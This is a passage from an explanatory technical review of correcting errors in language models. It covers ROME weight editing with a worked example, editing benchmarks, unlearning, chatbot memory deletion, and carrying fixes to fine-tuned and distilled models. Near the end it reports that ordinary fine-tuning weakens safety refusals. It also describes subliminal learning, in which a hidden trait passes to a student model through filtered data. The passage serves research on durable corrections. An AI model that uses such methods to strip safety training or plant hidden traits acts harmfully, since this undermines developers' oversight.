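Multiplying $W'$ by $k$ gives exactly $v$, so the table now returns the new value. For any other key $x$, the output changes by

$$W'x - Wx = (v - Wk)\,\frac{k^\top C^{-1}x}{k^\top C^{-1}k}.$$

The more $x$ overlaps with $k$, as measured through $C^{-1}$, the more the edit disturbs it.

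### A worked example

Real keys contain thousands of numbers, but two are enough to show the side effects. Let $W$ and $C$ both be the identity matrix, so that the table returns every key unchanged. We want the key $k = (1, 0)$ to return $v = (0, 1)$ instead. The gap $v - Wk$ is $(-1, 1)$, and the formula gives

$$W' = \begin{pmatrix}1&0\\0&1\end{pmatrix} + \begin{pmatrix}-1\\1\end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix}1&0\end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix}0&0\\1&1\end{pmatrix}.$$

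The edit succeeds, since $W'k = (0, 1)$. But it also unintentionally changes the output for another key, $(0.6, 0.8)$, which might represent a different landmark in Seattle. That output moves from $(0.6, 0.8)$ to $(0, 1.4)$. The output for the key $(0, 1)$ stays the same because that key has no overlap with $k$.

The matrix $C$ is there to limit such damage to keys that come up often. Suppose that $(0.6, 0.8)$ is very common in ordinary text, so that

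$$C = \begin{pmatrix}4.24&4.32\\4.32&6.76\end{pmatrix},$$

which is the identity plus nine occurrences of that key. The same edit now moves the output for $(0.6, 0.8)$ only to about $(0.51, 0.89)$. But the output for the rarer key $(0, 1)$, which the first version left alone, moves to about $(0.64, 0.36)$. In this example, $C$ protects the common key at the expense of the rare one. A real layer has far more room to avoid both, but facts that seldom appear in the sample text probably still get less protection.

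### Scoring an edit

Meng and colleagues built a set of 21,919 false statements, such as "The Space Needle is in Paris." They used false statements because the model initially assigns a higher probability to the true answer, so a change is easy to see. They measured the result with three scores.

- The *success score* is the share of edits after which the model gives the new answer a higher probability than the old one.
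- The *paraphrase score* is the same share for reworded prompts.
- The *neighbourhood score* uses related subjects for which the old answer is right, such as other landmarks in Seattle. It is the share of cases in which the model still gives the old answer a higher probability than the new one.

The table shows these scores for GPT-2 XL, in percent, with one edit at a time. MEND is another editing method, explained below.

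| Method | Success | Paraphrase | Neighbourhood |
|---|---|---|---|
| No edit | 22.2 | 24.7 | 78.1 |
| Fine-tuning one layer | 100.0 | 87.9 | 40.4 |
| The same, with a limit on how far weights can move | 99.1 | 48.7 | 70.3 |
| MEND | 99.1 | 65.4 | 37.9 |
| ROME | 100.0 | 96.4 | 75.4 |

The methods have similar success scores. Plain fine-tuning gets every edit right but also changes many related facts that should stay the same. For example, an edit that moves one Seattle landmark to Paris may move others there too. ROME does well on all three scores. But the scores are lenient, because they compare only two answers, and a third might be more likely than either.

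Even when an edit worked, the model edited with ROME could make up details to match it in longer answers. After an edit stating that the physicist Pierre Curie worked in medicine, the model wrote that Curie was known for inventing the first vaccine. ROME also works in one direction only. Changing what the model writes after "The Space Needle is" doesn't change what it writes after "The iconic landmark in Seattle is", which takes a second edit. Meng and colleagues intended ROME for studying how models store facts, not for large-scale use.

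### Other editing methods

MEMIT, from the same group, extends ROME to many facts. It calculates the changes for a batch of edits together and spreads them over several middle layers.

MEND trains a second, smaller network to edit the model. This network learns to take the weight change that ordinary fine-tuning on one corrected answer would produce and turn it into one that affects the model's other behavior less.

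AlphaEdit starts with a collection of facts to preserve and allows only changes that keep the outputs for those facts' keys unchanged. In the worked example, it could fully preserve the output for $(0.6, 0.8)$, but the output for $(0, 1)$ would then move even further, to $(0.75, 0.25)$. The result therefore depends heavily on which facts are in the collection.

SERAC stores corrections in a separate memory and leaves the model's weights unchanged. A small program checks whether each new question falls under a stored correction. If so, a second model answers using that correction. Otherwise, the original model answers. The developer can withdraw a bad correction by deleting it, and no number of corrections can damage the weights. But SERAC depends on the program correctly recognising which questions each correction covers. It is also of little use for open-weight models, since anyone who downloads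 only the weights gets none of the corrections.

How well an editing method works depends heavily on the model. *Can Fine-Tuning Erase Edits?* (Cheng, Youssef and colleagues, 2026) reports that the MEMIT method's success rate after 10,000 edits was 97% on GPT-J but 49% on Llama 2, and that later fine-tuning often undid edits that had worked.

### Tests closer to real use

Most editing studies test a model under conditions that no user can reproduce. If the correct answer has several words, the tester gives the model the correct earlier words before it predicts the next one, so an early mistake can't affect the rest. The tester also stops the model's answer once it is as long as the correct one.

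Yang, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *The Mirage of Model Editing*, dropped both aids. They collected 19,249 questions from three standard question sets and edited only the answers that a model had got wrong. Another language model then judged the full answers. On Llama 2, six editing methods corrected 38.5% of the answers on average, compared with about 96% under the usual tests.

That average includes two methods that did especially badly, GRACE (1%) and WISE (22%). The other four averaged 52%, with fine-tuning at 61% and ROME at 59%.

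Much of the gap between the two kinds of test comes from where the answer stops. In a controlled comparison, Llama 3 edited with ROME got 95% of answers right when the tester cut them off at the right length, and 48% when the model decided where to stop. With fine-tuning, the score fell from 100% to 20%. One edited model repeated "Wilhelm Conrad Röntgen" over and over. Another, asked when April Fools' Day ends at noon, gave the expected "April 1st" and continued "ends at noon on April 2nd". The false addition is a problem for users in a way that the repetition isn't. The realistic tests are therefore a good guide to whether the answers are usable, but they underestimate how often the new fact got into the weights.

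Repeated editing is a more serious problem. After 1,000 sequential edits with ROME or MEMIT, models got at most 0.2% of the edited answers right and could hardly answer unrelated questions. Fine-tuned models still got 40% right on average. When the researchers used MEMIT to make 100 edits in five batches, success on the first batch fell sharply as they added later batches. A developer who releases small corrections every week would run into this problem.

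#### A better way to fine-tune

Several of the same researchers then showed that changing the training procedure prevents most of this damage (Yang, Tang and colleagues, 2025, *Fine-tuning Done Right in Model Editing*). Editing studies had usually trained the model on one fact until it got that fact right, then moved on to the next, so later edits overwrote earlier ones. Ordinary fine-tuning instead goes through the whole set of facts several times. Switching to this procedure, with no other change, raised success on 1,000 edits from 75% to nearly 100% on Llama 3 and from 41% to 100% on Mistral.

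Their full method, LocFT-BF, also trains on several facts at a time and changes the weights of only one layer or part of a layer. The next table shows results, in percent, for Llama 3 after 3,000 edits, on tests where the model wrote its own answers. General ability is the average score on five standard tests, which was 57.3 before editing.

| Method | Edited questions right | Reworded questions right | General ability |
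|---|---|---|---|
| MEMIT | 26.2 | 23.3 | 25.7 |
| AlphaEdit | 64.5 | 40.6 | 54.7 |
| LocFT-BF | 99.0 | 75.8 | 57.0 |

AlphaEdit's result doesn't carry over to other models. Mistral and Qwen, another open-weight model, each answered about 3% of the same edited questions correctly after being edited with AlphaEdit, while accuracy with LocFT-BF stayed at 99%.

The researchers also found that training almost any layer was enough to make the edits succeed. This casts doubt on the reason for tracing a fact to a particular layer, as ROME does, because the layer where a model recalls a fact may not be the only or best place to change it. The choice of layer still affected how well the model handled reworded questions and how much general ability it kept.

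Researchers made 100,000 edits to a Qwen model with 72 billion weights in their largest test. The model answered 99.8% of the edited questions correctly, and its general ability score fell only from 64.8 to 62.5. This is strong evidence that large numbers of edits need not ruin a model. But it answered only 57.6% of reworded questions correctly. If the edited facts were drug doses, about two in five reworded questions would still get a wrong answer. Training on several wordings of each fact would probably help, since the edits used only one.

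A developer can also test each edit before releasing it. In *Keel* (2026), an advanced model edits another model's weights so that fewer of the second model's answers get cut off. Several editors work independently, and separate software tests their edits on 1,000 questions that none of the editors saw. The software accepts an edit only if it clearly reduces cut-off answers and improves accuracy, then keeps the most accurate of the accepted edits. That edit changes a behaviour rather than a fact, but the same kind of test would suit factual corrections if it included reworded questions and related facts.

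### Facts that follow from the edited one

Correcting one fact often requires changing others. If a drug's maximum daily dose is half what a model had stated, the maximum number of tablets is also half. Cohen and colleagues (2024) call these further changes *ripple effects*. Hase, Hofweber and colleagues (2024), in *Fundamental Problems With Model Editing*, cite that work as evidence that edits often fail to update the related facts.

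Hase and colleagues added a test of consequences that are likely but not certain. They trained a small model with 83 million weights on text about an invented world in which, for example, where people studied affects what job they probably have. They also fitted a statistical model to the same text and used it to calculate how probable each job is once the place of study changes. These probabilities gave them an exact standard for the edited model's answers.

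The edited model got the edited fact right every time, but it got only 1% of answers right on related questions about the same person where the edit should have changed the answer. In one case, the person's new place of study made "politician" the most likely job, but the model still answered "Hollywood producer".

The 1% figure comes from a single editing method and a very small model, which hadn't properly learned the meaning of words like "and" and "not" even before the edits. Hase and colleagues accept that a larger model might do better. The studies with the best editing results don't show whether it would, because they measured how models handled rewordings and whether they kept their general ability, which doesn't test whether the consequences of an edited fact also changed.

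#### Is it clear what an edit should do?

Hase and colleagues also list 12 conceptual problems with model editing. Three of them matter most for corrections.

A new fact may not determine what else is true. If a model learns that Barack Obama and Justin Trudeau come from the same country, should it treat both as American or both as Canadian? This ambiguity is common when the new information is only that an old claim is wrong.

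Most tests also replace a true answer with a false one, as in the Space Needle example. Hase and others found earlier that putting falsehoods into a model is easier than correcting its mistakes, so these tests may make correction look easier than it is. *The Mirage of Model Editing* avoids this problem because it uses only questions the models had answered incorrectly.

A model may not have one consistent set of beliefs. It learned from text by many authors and may imitate different authors in different contexts. An edit could then change its answers in one context but not another, which might partly explain why edits fail on reworded questions.

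The first problem is especially awkward for retractions, because editing methods need a new answer to replace the old one and a retraction often supplies none. For the claim that green coffee extract reduces obesity, the right answer may be something like "the study behind this claim has been retracted". A developer could train a model to give that answer, but the tests above all use definite answers, such as a name or a place, so they are weak evidence of how well it would work.

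Hase and colleagues still think model editing is necessary. A developer can make a narrow correction without deciding whether a model has beliefs. The developer can list the main questions whose answers should change, train the model on those as well as the corrected fact, and test it on others left out of the training. This works for a drug dose but is much harder for a finding that many other claims depend on.

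### Unlearning and retraining

Developers could instead use unlearning to remove the influence of the faulty source. Researchers call the data to be removed the *forget set*, and the natural standard for success is a model retrained from scratch without it. If $\Theta'$ is the model after unlearning and $\Theta_R$ the retrained one, unlearning succeeds approximately when

$$\mathrm{Dist}\big(\mathcal{L}(\Theta'), \mathcal{L}(\Theta_R)\big) \le \tau.$$

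Training is partly random, so the procedure could produce a range of models, written here as $\mathcal{L}$. $\mathrm{Dist}$ is a chosen measure of how much two such ranges differ, and $\tau$ is the largest difference allowed.

Yoon, Jun and No argue that researchers should use the term "unlearning" only in this sense. Their 2026 paper, also called *Position*, is unrelated to the proposal for a refutations track at conferences. They object that many studies call it unlearning when a model refuses a question, gives a replacement answer or becomes less likely to produce certain words. A model that refuses everything about a topic can get a perfect score on a test of whether it still gives the old answers, even though a model retrained without the forget set might answer some of those questions correctly from other sources.

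Perfectly unlearning a retracted paper leaves its error in place if the training text also contains reviews and news articles that repeat the claim, because a model retrained without the paper would still have learned the claim from them. To remove the error, the developer would have to add all those texts to the forget set, which means finding them first. Editing the model's answer could correct the error for users without meeting the definition of unlearning.

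One objection to the strict definition is that users mostly care about what a model answers. Yoon, Jun and No agree that controlling the answers is often enough, but want researchers to call it something else. Another objection is that nobody can afford to retrain a huge model just for comparison. The three researchers suggest using a substitute, such as a smaller model or a version saved before training on the data in question, and stating clearly what it is. They would also accept "unlearning" as an umbrella term if researchers added qualifiers and tied each one to a specific guarantee. The strict standard seems to be the wrong target for correcting errors, but the terminology still matters. If a developer announces that it has "unlearned" a retracted paper, users should be able to tell whether the wrong answer is gone.

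Retraining takes less computation if a developer splits the training data into parts, trains on each separately and, after a deletion, retrains only the part affected. Xu, Du and colleagues say in *FIT to Forget* (2026) that even this takes far too much computation for large language models, so most recent work uses approximate methods. One of these, *gradient ascent*, reverses normal training to make the model less likely to produce the text it is meant to forget. In their test on Llama 3, using it once did little harm, but after only 25 deletion requests in a row, accuracy had dropped quickly on the material the model was supposed to keep. Their method skips repetitive requests, treats influential data more cautiously and changes only the most relevant layers. They report that models keep most of their ability after as many as 300 requests.

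Knowledge can also come back after unlearning has apparently removed it, sometimes after a little further training. In *Open Problems in Machine Unlearning for AI Safety*, Barez, Fu and colleagues (2025) think unlearning works best for specific, identifiable data, such as one person's private details, and is less suited to knowledge that a model can reconstruct from what remains. A false claim that many texts repeat is probably somewhere between these two cases.

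Retraining a model from scratch on corrected text avoids the side effects of editing. This is far too expensive to do for a single error, but developers train new models regularly and can correct the training text each time. A new model will still learn the error if enough uncorrected copies remain in the text.

### Deleting a fact from a chatbot's memory

Some wrong facts come from the user and never enter the model's weights. ChatGPT, Microsoft's Copilot and Google's Gemini can keep past conversations, and ChatGPT and Copilot also save short notes about the user. When the model writes a reply, the software gives it relevant parts of this stored text. Deleting one stored message often doesn't remove a wrong fact, because other messages contain the same information.

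In September 2026, Ohrimenko showed in *Eternal Sunshine of the Spotless Mind* that ChatGPT, Copilot and Gemini could all reveal information that a user had tried to delete. ChatGPT mentioned a fact that the user had asked it to forget. In Copilot, removing a fact from the saved notes left it in the chat history, and a later reply referred to it. Gemini lets users delete individual messages, but its remaining replies still revealed the deleted information.

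Suppose a user writes "I live in Paris" and the chatbot confirms it. The chatbot later gives the user two pieces of advice based on the location, without naming the city. If someone then deletes the two messages that mention Paris, the model can still work out where the user lives from the advice. This can happen even if the software shows the model only the last few messages, because each reply can pass on information from earlier ones.

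Ohrimenko's remedy is to record which messages the model had in front of it when it wrote each reply. Deleting a message $m$ then means deleting everything in the set

$$\mathrm{Dep}(m) = \{m\} \cup \bigcup_{m'} \mathrm{Dep}(m'),$$

where $m'$ runs over the replies that the model wrote with $m$ in front of it. The set includes indirect dependents, such as a reply based on another reply that used $m$. If the model always saw the whole conversation, deleting an early message would wipe out every reply after it. Ohrimenko's system, DeLLM, therefore retrieves at most five relevant past messages for each new question.

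In a test of DeLLM, simulated users told two small OpenAI models personal facts and then asked them to remove some. An ordinary chatbot with memory that was only told to forget still answered 96% and 98.5% of questions about the removed facts correctly, depending on the model. With DeLLM, both models answered 2.5% correctly, close to the 1–2% for models without memory. With DeLLM, they also answered all the questions about the remaining facts correctly.

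Finding and removing messages similar to the deleted one worked much worse. When the search was broad enough to remove the fact about as thoroughly as DeLLM did, it also removed so many other messages that the chatbot answered only 26% of questions about the remaining facts.

DeLLM has drawbacks too. On one set of long human conversations, one of the models answered 79% of questions correctly with DeLLM, compared with 84% when it saw everything. DeLLM also misses links between the user's own messages. If the same user had mentioned running along the Seine, that message would stay, because the model didn't write it. For now, someone who has told a chatbot something wrong or private is better off deleting the whole conversation and any saved notes based on it, even though this also removes things worth keeping.

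## Does a correction to a base model carry over to its fine-tuned versions?

Editing or retraining a base model corrects only that model's weights. A fine-tuned version made before the fix has its own weights, so it keeps the wrong answer until its owner updates it. A version made after the fix starts with the corrected weights, but fine-tuning changes them and may undo the correction.

### When fine-tuning comes after the fix

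Cheng and colleagues measured how often fine-tuning undoes an edit. They edited a model, fine-tuned it on common-sense questions unrelated to the edited facts, and then tested those facts again. They compared 254 configurations, varying the model, editing method, number of edits and kind of fine-tuning. *Full fine-tuning* adjusts every weight. *LoRA*, a very common alternative that uses fewer computing resources, leaves the model's original weights unchanged and trains a small set of extra weights, called an *adapter*, whose effect is added to that of the originals.

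The table shows the success rate of 100 edits, in percent, on a standard question set called zsRE.

| Model and editing method | Before fine-tuning | After LoRA | After full fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-J, MEMIT | 99.07 | 88.79 | 97.95 |
| GPT-J, AlphaEdit | 99.33 | 84.74 | 98.50 |
| GPT-2 XL, MEMIT | 80.00 | 58.37 | 81.16 |
| GPT-2 XL, AlphaEdit | 97.18 | 67.80 | 18.04 |
| Llama 2, MEMIT | 86.03 | 76.30 | 22.67 |
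| Llama 2, AlphaEdit | 93.33 | 57.96 | 21.83 |

(The paper's tables disagree about which figures belong to LoRA and which to a variant called DoRA, but the two gave similar results in most cases.)

Full fine-tuning hardly affected the edits in GPT-J, but it cut their success in Llama 2 by about three quarters. In GPT-2 XL, the result depended on the editing method. LoRA's effects were less extreme, but it weakened the edits at least somewhat in every case. So neither kind of fine-tuning reliably preserves edits, and a developer who finds that a fix survives in one model can't assume that it will in another.

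Losses usually grew with the number of edits. With 10,000 MEMIT edits, fine-tuning with LoRA lowered the success rate from 97% to 67% on GPT-J and from 63% to 20% on GPT-2 XL. The training material matters too. After fine-tuning on HotpotQA, a set of factual questions, GPT-J got 76% of 100 edits right, compared with 90% after fine-tuning on the common-sense questions.

Cheng and colleagues also counted the individual edits that worked at first and failed after fine-tuning. The largest loss they reported on zsRE was 25%, for 10,000 AlphaEdit edits in GPT-J. But the success rate in the same case fell from 90% to 50%, so at least 44% of the working edits must have failed if both measures counted the same thing. The 25% therefore probably understates the loss.

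### Edited facts against facts learned in training

Fine-tuning can make a model forget what it knows, so it matters whether it forgets corrections faster than other knowledge. Wen and Zhang (2025) tested this in *On the Retention of Edited Knowledge in Fine-Tuned Language Models*. They took 150 facts that a model knew well, replaced 50 of them with falsehoods, such as the claim that Apple developed Windows Mobile 6.5, and left the other 100 unedited. They also removed any training text that shared keywords with either group, so that fine-tuning couldn't contradict the edited facts or reinforce the unedited ones.

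After fine-tuning on questions and answers, Llama 3 still gave 37% of the answers edited with ROME, 63% of those edited by plain fine-tuning, and 82% of those edited with MALMEN, which, like MEND, trains a second network to make the edits. For unedited facts, it gave 82–83% of the answers.

Fine-tuning erased more of MALMEN's edits than of the unedited facts, although both ended at similar levels. The edits fell from 100% to 82% during fine-tuning. The unedited facts had already fallen from 100% to about 80% during the editing step, and fine-tuning reduced them only slightly further.

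A high probability for the edited answer right after an edit doesn't guarantee that the edit will last through fine-tuning. In GPT-2 XL, answers edited with ROME had a probability above 99%, compared with about 60% for unedited facts, yet the unedited facts lasted better.

When a correction fades, the model may give a third answer instead of returning to the old one. In the Windows Mobile example, the probability of "Apple" fell from 99% to about 5%, and the most likely answer became "Intel" rather than the original "Microsoft". Cheng and colleagues describe a model that placed an engraver's job in Paris before the edit, in Philadelphia after it, and in London after fine-tuning. If the fact were a drug dose, the model might give a third dose that is also wrong, and a developer who checked only for the old error would miss it.

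### Is the old error better anchored than its correction?

Wen and Zhang suggest that the original facts last longer than edits because the model learned them from many differently worded texts and stores them across many layers. An edit typically uses one wording and changes one or a few layers.

Ji, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Resist Alignment*, make a more general argument about why later training has less lasting effects. They compare a model to two springs joined end to end. The same force stretches both, but the stiffer one stretches less. In the comparison, a larger body of training text is a stiffer spring:

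$$|D_1|\,\Delta_1 \approx |D_2|\,\Delta_2.$$

Here $|D_1|$ and $|D_2|$ are the amounts of text in the original and later training, and $\Delta_1$ and $\Delta_2$ are how far a further round of training moves the model from what it learned in each. If the original training used 10,000 times as much text, the further round moves the model about 10,000 times as far from what it learned in the later training as from what it learned in the original.

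Ji and colleagues trained models to write positive film reviews or give safe answers, then trained them on a smaller number of opposite examples. Models given more positive or safe examples started out better but deteriorated faster before levelling off. The initial decline was steeper in larger models and in those with more pretraining. This is a harsher test than ordinary fine-tuning because the second round was designed to reverse the first.

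For a retracted finding, the comparison would be between the amount of text that repeats it and the amount that corrects it. If hundreds of papers and news stories repeat a claim and the developer corrects it with one edited sentence, the error probably influences the model more than the correction does.

The editing experiments support this only in part. Wen and Zhang replaced well-known facts with invented ones, so a great deal of text supported the old facts. A mistaken claim from an obscure paper may have very little text supporting it, and a correction might then last just as well. Some of the zsRE edits, however, corrected real mistakes. One model had placed Ramalinaceae, a family of lichens, in an order of flowering plants. The edit supplied the right order, Lecanorales, but after fine-tuning the model answered "Ramalinaceae", losing the correction without returning to the old error.

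Cheng and colleagues also noticed that the edits that survived tended to have common words as answers, such as "English" or "piano", while the lost ones had rarer words. This pattern comes from a handful of examples, but if it holds, corrections to specialised research would be more likely to be lost because they often involve rarer words.

All these models are small and old by the standards of December 2026. The studies also didn't test LocFT-BF, the improved fine-tuning method that did best in the editing tests, so nobody knows whether its edits would last longer.

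### Protecting the edited layers

Wen and Zhang found that edits lasted longer if they *froze* the edited layer, leaving its weights unchanged during fine-tuning. When they edited an early layer of GPT-2 XL, which has 48 layers, and fine-tuned only those after the 40th, the edited facts lasted as well as the unedited ones. Training a group of five layers centred on the edited one did the most harm.

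Cheng and colleagues report the opposite for Llama 2, where freezing the edited layers preserved fewer edits than training every layer. That result may come from a copying error. The success rates they give for training every layer, 98% after 100 edits and 90.55% after 1,000, are identical to figures for GPT-2 XL elsewhere in the paper, where Llama 2's own figures are 61–66% and 52–57%. Freezing the edited layers gave slightly higher rates than these, 72% and 60%.

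ROME's formula suggests why it matters which layers somebody trains. An edit changes the value that a layer returns for a subject's key, and the layers before it produce that key. If fine-tuning alters those earlier layers, the key $k$ becomes a different key $\tilde k$, and the share of the edit that still comes through is

$$\frac{k^\top C^{-1}\tilde k}{k^\top C^{-1}k}.$$

If $C$ is the identity matrix in the earlier worked example, moving the key from $(1, 0)$ to $(0.8, 0.6)$ leaves 80% of the edit. Training only later layers doesn't move the key, so the edited layer still returns exactly the new value, although the later layers may use it differently. This fits Wen and Zhang's best result.

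Freezing the edited layers has practical drawbacks. The people who fine-tune a model have to know which layers its developer edited, and the model will learn less from their data. After enough corrections, there may be no unedited layers left to train.

### Carrying a fix to versions that already exist

The owner of a version made before the fix first has to learn that it needs one. After that, there are four main options.

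#### Repeating the edit

The owner can make the same edit in the fine-tuned version. This avoids the risk of training undoing the edit, as long as the version isn't trained again. But the software has to recalculate the change for that version's weights, and a method that works on the base model may fail on the fine-tuned version.

Later edits can also damage earlier ones, as they did with MEMIT. *EvoEdit* (2025) reports that after 2,000 edits with AlphaEdit, the accuracy of the first 100 had fallen by 53%. The drop was 2% with EvoEdit, which updates its record of what to protect as it makes edits. An owner who adds corrections in successive batches should therefore retest the old ones.

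*One for All* (2025) describes a way to avoid repeating the edit in every model. The developer edits one small model, which then runs alongside each large one. For each question, the small model estimates whether an edit applies, and the software uses that estimate to mix the two models' predictions. One round of 1,000 zsRE edits scored an average of 0.92 out of 1 across Llama 2, Mistral and GPT-J, compared with 0.82 for the best method that edited each model separately. Results were worse on CounterFact, the set of false statements that Meng and colleagues built, where the three models kept only 53–62% of the unrelated answers that should not have changed. These scores also come from the lenient kind of test, in which the tester supplies the correct earlier words.

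*MindBridge* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) proposes a reusable memory of corrections that connects to different models, so that developers don't lose all their edits whenever they update a model. Both approaches still depend on each owner installing the extra component.

#### Adding the weight difference

If the developer publishes the corrected base model, the owner can subtract the old base's weights from the new ones and add the difference to the fine-tuned version. With $B$ for the old base, $B'$ for the corrected one and $F$ for the fine-tuned version, the result is

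$$F' = F + (B' - B) = B' + (F - B).$$

This is equivalent to starting with the corrected base and adding everything the fine-tuning changed, as the right-hand side shows. The method needs no training data and very little computation, but the models must have the same structure.

Lin, Balasubramanian and colleagues (2025) tested this with two releases of Llama in *Efficient Model Development through Fine-tuning Transfer*. They took the difference between the Llama 3.0 base model and its version fine-tuned to follow instructions, and added it to the Llama 3.1 base model. The resulting model kept the skills of the fine-tuned Llama 3.0, scoring 79.8% on school maths problems, compared with 81.1% for the old version, and 83.3% on following instructions, compared with 76.6%. When they transferred fine-tuning for Turkish in the same way, the score stayed at 43.2%.

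So the effects of fine-tuning carried over to the new base model. For corrections, it matters more whether the new base model's improvements survive as well. The instruction-tuning experiment can't show this, because the two base models started with almost the same scores (55.6% and 56.6% on the maths problems).

The method also works only between closely related models. Lin and colleagues used copies of the OLMo 2 model saved at five stages of its training. Moving maths fine-tuning from the fourth copy to the fifth gave a score of 77.1%, slightly better than fine-tuning the fifth directly (75.5%). Moving it from the second copy to the fifth gave 17.3%, far below the 65.5% the fifth scored without fine-tuning. A base model with a few corrected facts is normally very close to the original, so this method should suit small fixes better than new releases. *Update Your Transformer to the Latest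 Release* (2025) offers a way to move fine-tuning between releases without retraining, but leaves transfer between models with different numbers of layers to future work.

*DKL* (2026) applies the same arithmetic to facts. Training new facts into an instruction-tuned model can make it worse at following instructions, so the method trains them into an adapter on the base model and adds that adapter to the instruction-tuned one. *GIFT* (2026) refines this transfer by using the instruction-tuned model's confidence to guide training on the base model. A developer could publish a correction as a small adapter file that owners of fine-tuned versions could add to their models. But if their fine-tuning has moved the relevant keys, the correction may transfer only partly.

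#### Replacing the base under an adapter

An owner who used LoRA can keep the adapter and replace the base model with the corrected one. The adapter was trained to work with the old weights, though, so this option may not be as easy as it seems.

*ReLoRA* (Xu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) trained Llama 3.1 further on several kinds of text and attached an old adapter to each updated model. Every combination did worse than the original model with the adapter, but better than the updated model without one. *Heirloom* (Chen, Ni and colleagues, 2026) tested adapters trained on how 19 people tag films. After an update that kept the model's structure, the copied adapters were 7.2 percentage points less accurate on average and changed 23% of the answers that had been right. A correction to one fact is a much smaller update, so it should do less damage.

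Retraining the adapters fixes this but takes a lot of computing time. Xu and colleagues estimate that retraining 2,000 adapters at four hours each would take 8,000 hours on a specialised processor. Their method starts from a mixture of the old adapter and the base model's changes, and produces a new adapter up to 8.9 times faster. Chen and colleagues instead train the new adapter to imitate the old model's answers, which lets a phone update it without keeping the user's past choices. In film tagging, this came within 1.7 points of ordinary retraining in three larger upgrades. It would be a poor choice for a correction if the new adapter also imitated the old model's wrong answer.

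Sometimes the owner of a fine-tuned version has no choice about whether the base model changes. Apple's *Foundation Models adapter training* tells app developers to train a separate adapter for each version of its on-device language model. Apple's last training toolkit doesn't work with version 27 of its operating systems, and a reply in the developer forum thread *Adapter Training Toolkit* confirms that Apple no longer supports adapters from that version on. People who update their devices get the new base model and any fixes in it, but their apps can no longer use adapters.

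#### Redoing the fine-tuning

An owner who still has the training data can fine-tune the corrected base model from the start, which gives a version that properly fits the corrected model. Adding the old weight difference before fine-tuning can improve the result. In the OLMo 2 tests, this raised the final maths score from 75.5% to between 77.2% and 78.8%, depending on which copy the difference came from. The combination that had scored 17.3% without further fine-tuning reached 78.7% with it.

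However, this again means fine-tuning after the fix, which can remove the correction. It probably makes sense to add the corrected fact to the training examples, test it afterwards in several wordings, and repeat the edit if necessary. None of these studies tested that whole sequence.

### Do safety corrections behave the same way?

Later fine-tuning can also weaken corrections to a model's behaviour, such as training it to refuse dangerous requests. *SafeTune* (2026) cites studies in which ordinary fine-tuning, with no harmful examples, made models from several open-weight families more willing to help with harmful requests. *Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection* (2026) builds on the spring comparison and links the effect especially to training examples that differ most from the model's own answers. If that is right, owners could preserve more of the safety training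 by choosing their examples carefully.

The damage fine-tuning does to safety varies a lot between models. Han and Takahashi (2026), in *Safety Direction Adapter*, compared public fine-tuned versions with their base models and found that average safety had fallen in one family but not in another. Their sample included some deliberately unsafe versions, so it doesn't show what happens to a typical fine-tuned version.

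They also made one patch from each base model and added it to many of its fine-tuned versions without retraining them. This improved safety on average, though in one model family it came with a sharper trade-off against needless refusals and general ability. The result is more encouraging than the evidence on correcting facts. A likely reason is that refusing dangerous requests is one broad tendency that related models share, so the same patch can work in many of them, whereas each wrong fact needs its own correction.

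## What happens to errors passed on through a model's outputs?

A fine-tuned version shares most of its structure and history with its base model, so its owner can often add a patch or a weight difference to it. People also pass on errors without copying weights, by training other models on a model's answers or publishing those answers in papers and on websites. Fixing the original model doesn't change the models trained on its answers or the answers already published.

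### How a distilled model picks up an error

A distilled model, or *student*, learns from its teacher's output. Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026), in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, distinguish two ways of doing this. With *hard labels*, the student trains on the teacher's written answers as if they were ordinary text. With *soft labels*, it trains on the probabilities that the teacher gives to every possible next word. One version of soft-label training adjusts the student's weights to reduce

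$$\sum_v p_T(v)\,\log\frac{p_T(v)}{p_S(v)}$$

at each position in the text, where $v$ runs over the possible next words and $p_T(v)$ and $p_S(v)$ are the teacher's and student's probabilities. The sum is zero only when the two agree on every word.

Suppose the teacher gives the wrong dose of a drug 70% of the time and the right dose 30% of the time. With hard labels, about 70% of the training answers about that dose are wrong. With soft labels, the student learns the 70% more directly. In both cases the error is in the student's own weights, which don't change when the developer corrects the teacher. To correct the student, its owner has to collect new answers from the corrected teacher and train on them, or edit the student separately.

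This can happen between any two models, because the wrong dose is in the text the student trains on. Research on *subliminal learning* suggests that a student can sometimes pick up an error even if developers first delete the answers that contain it.

### Traits that pass through unrelated data

Alex Cloud and colleagues described subliminal learning in 2025. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026) also describes the experiment.

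1. The researchers give the teacher a standing instruction, such as "You love cats", and ask it to continue lists of random numbers.
2. They discard every answer that contains anything other than numbers in the requested format.
3. They fine-tune a student on the remaining lists, without the instruction about cats. The student starts from the same base model as the teacher.
4. They ask the student questions such as "What is your favorite animal?"

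The student often names the teacher's animal, even though it was trained only on numbers. Cloud and colleagues found this reliably in OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 models. In Qwen2.5, an open-weight model, they found it for only four animals (cat, penguin, panda and phoenix).

In *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning*, Feng, Springer and colleagues (2026) repeated the experiment with 25,800 lists from a teacher model that favoured cats. A student trained with the smallest possible LoRA adapter named the cat as its favourite animal 87% of the time, compared with 3% for a fully fine-tuned student. The 87% is closer to a maximum than to a typical result, because the researchers reported each setup at the learning rate (the size of the training steps) that gave the strongest effect.

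#### Why the base model matters

Cloud and colleagues found no transfer between models that had started from different random weights. Their explanation concerns those starting weights, and a simplified version of it is short. Let the student start at weights $\theta_0$ and let the teacher have weights $\theta_0 + \delta$, where $\delta$ is a small change that makes it love cats. On any prompt, the two models' outputs differ by about $g\cdot\delta$, where $g$ measures how much the output depends on each weight. A training step that brings the student's output closer to the teacher's changes the student's weights by $\eta\,(g\cdot\delta)\,g$, where $\eta$ is the learning rate. The overlap between this step and the teacher's change is

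$$\delta\cdot\eta\,(g\cdot\delta)\,g = \eta\,(g\cdot\delta)^2 \ge 0.$$

The overlap can't be negative, whatever the prompt is about, so training on numbers tends to move the student towards the teacher's other traits.

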